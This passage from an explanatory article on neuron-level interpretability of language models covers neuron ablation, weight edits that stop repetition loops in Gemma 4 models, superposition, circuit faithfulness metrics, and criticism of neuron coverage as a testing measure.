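Balogh concludes that neuron 2123 indicates the condition without causing it, and compares it to a display that shows a vote count. The model's structure supports this, because neurons in one layer don't receive each other's outputs. Neuron 2123 therefore could not have switched on the rest of Layer 11 at the same token, although his term "exception handler" suggests that it does. Layer 11 is also the last layer, so the neuron can affect the prediction only through its own output column.

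For the same reason, later layers can't have compensated for the neuron's removal, so the null result is more convincing than it would be in an earlier layer. But the result applies only to this one neuron. Balogh doesn't report switching off the seven usually-on neurons together, or switching off other neurons as a control.

He also suggests skipping the MLP where all seven neurons are on, because the average probability of the correct token there is 15% lower with the MLP than without it. But perplexity rose 10.1% when he removed the MLP at those tokens. The two measures can disagree because perplexity heavily penalises very low probabilities. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 with the MLP, and 0.9 and 0.02 without it. Removing the MLP raises the average probability from 0.40 to 0.46, but it also raises perplexity from 3.8 to 7.5. The MLP may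 therefore help at these tokens by preventing a few very bad predictions.

### When changing one neuron stops a loop

Balogh measured each prediction separately on existing text, so he could not have detected an effect that builds up as a model generates its own text. Lazaridis and colleagues may have found one in their study of repetition loops in four Gemma 4 models. They looked for small, permanent changes to the weights that would stop the loops:

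1. Generate answers to eight prompts that ask for lists, using eight random seeds, both with and without written-out reasoning. This gives 128 answers per model.
2. In one looping answer, set each layer's attention or MLP to zero in turn and measure the change in the probability of the repeated token.
3. Rank the neurons in promising layers by activation times gradient.
4. Zero, strengthen or reverse the output columns of high-ranking neurons, and generate the answers again to see which edit works best.
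5. Test that edit on 96 new answers to four reworded prompts and two new ones, with new seeds.

In the mixture-of-experts model, 26B, they ranked and switched off whole experts instead of neurons.

In the smallest model, E2B, the repeated word came from layers 13 to 15. Zeroing the MLP in layer 13 lowered the word's probability from 0.99997 to 0.017. But the edits that worked best were in earlier layers, and the most important neuron was neuron 3513 in layer 10. Zeroing it at the looping position changed the word's probability by less than 0.0001, so testing only that position would have missed its importance. Lazaridis and colleagues think its small effect in favour of the repeated word accumulates over hundreds of tokens.

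Zeroing the three highest-ranking neurons in layer 10 reduced the number of loops in the 128 answers from 13 to 4. Reversing the sign of neuron 3513's output column stopped all 13. After this edit, the neuron still fires but writes the opposite of what it wrote before, so the edit is neither "off" nor "on". A binary record can't provide the sign or strength of such an edit.

The one-neuron edit did much worse on the new answers. It stopped five loops but started three, so the number of loops fell only from 6 to 4, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.73). A second version, which reversed the neuron at 80% strength and tripled the output of a neuron in layer 12, reduced the number of loops from 6 to 1. With either version, only 81 of the 96 answers ended naturally, compared with 90 without an edit.

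Lazaridis and colleagues compared their main edits with five random edits per model. The random edits changed the same number of neurons or experts as the main edits, in the same layers and in the same way.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 96 new answers | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | two neurons changed | 6 → 1 | only without reasoning |
| E4B | three neurons zeroed | 18 → 2 | yes |
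| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 13 → 3 | only with reasoning |
| 26B | three experts switched off | 9 → 6 | no |

The evidence is strongest for E4B. With only five random edits for comparison, a selected edit that was no better would still have a one in six chance of coming first, but the gap in E4B was large. With reasoning, 4% of answers looped under the selected edit and 13% under the random edits. Without reasoning, the figures were 0% and 17%. However, the random neurons were not matched for firing rate and may have been less active than the selected ones.

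Even the successful edits don't identify a fixed set of "loop neurons". When the researchers ranked neurons separately for different loops from the same prompt, the top 100 overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. All the loops in the new answers came from the four reworded prompts, so it's also unclear how well the edits work on other tasks.

Stopping loops didn't always help the model finish. On three difficult prompts with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the 31B edit reduced the number of answers stuck in exact loops from 24 to 10 out of 48. But the number stuck in endless self-correction rose from 6 to 26, and the number that finished naturally fell from 16 to 10.

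### Neurons with several meanings

A more basic objection to on/off records is that neurons may be the wrong units. A model may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons, which researchers call superposition. One neuron then serves several features, and one feature uses several neurons. Here is an example with two neurons and three features:

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
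|---|---|---|
| A | on | off |
| B | off | on |
| C | on | on |
| A and B | on | on |

If neuron 1 is on, the text may contain feature A or feature C. Even the full pattern is ambiguous, because C alone gives the same bits as A and B together. Switching neuron 1 off affects both A and C, so a change in the model's behaviour doesn't show which feature was responsible.

Arora and colleagues offer a partial reply. In their study of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough for a model to perform a task. They measured performance *m* as the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents", then calculated

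$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

For $m_{\text{circuit}}$, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation. For $m_{\text{rest}}$, they did this to the neurons in the circuit, and for $m_{\text{none}}$, to all neurons. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the difference in scores is 4 for the full model, 0 with every neuron at its average, 3.6 with only the circuit left unchanged, and 0.2 with only the rest left unchanged. Then faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

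About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, gave nearly perfect values on both measures. A similarly small number of features was needed from sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed partly because they expected single neurons to be hard to interpret.

Arora and colleagues also gave 50 questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", to a version of the model trained to follow instructions. They multiplied the activation of a single neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

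These results show that a few neurons can control a narrow behaviour, but the same neurons might do something else in other texts, so the results don't establish that each neuron has one meaning. The circuits also kept the neurons' continuous activations, so the experiment doesn't test whether on/off values would be enough to reproduce the behaviour. A researcher could test this by replacing each activation in the circuit with the neuron's average "on" or "off" value and measuring faithfulness again.

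### What happened to neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that a set of tests switches on at least once. It shows what can go wrong when a number based on on/off states becomes a goal. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard methods for generating adversarial images by adding a term that favours switching on more neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks and compared coverage with three properties of a good test set.

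| Property | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Finds errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Leads to a balanced range of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that coverage may still have uses. Their method may also have produced some of the negative results. Each image had to both fool the network and switch on more neurons, so putting more weight on coverage could have weakened the attack.

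*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compares 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, so differences in size can't affect its result, though they may have affected *DeepGauge*'s. Test sets with a larger share of adversarial images tended to score lower on a more elaborate coverage measure (correlation −0.54). The dispute continues. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review a newer measure that treats layers separately in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*.

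This criticism doesn't refute using on/off patterns to compare tokens, since those patterns aren't pooled across inputs. It applies more directly to neuron counts. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some image classes have higher coverage by default, so raising coverage pushed the networks towards predicting those classes. Selecting a language model's answers by how many neurons they activate could likewise favour certain topics or wording.

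### Signs that a causal claim may be wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern predicts well only on the text used to find it | Chance, or features of that text | Test new prompts, topics and random seeds |
| A text-only classifier predicts equally well | The pattern reflects wording or topic | Compare cases with matched wording, then intervene |
| Switching a neuron off changes nothing | It only indicates the behaviour, others replace it, or its effect builds up slowly | Switch off correlated neurons together and generate full answers |
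| Forcing a neuron on makes all output worse | The chosen value is too large | Try several values from the neuron's usual range |
| Random neurons have a similar effect | General damage | Match layer, firing rate and output magnitude, and use at least 19 random sets |
| Each sample of data selects different neurons | Many neurons carry similar information | Repeat the selection and test groups of similar neurons |
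| The measured behaviour improves but the answers don't | The measure misses other failures | Check accuracy, completeness and whether answers finish |
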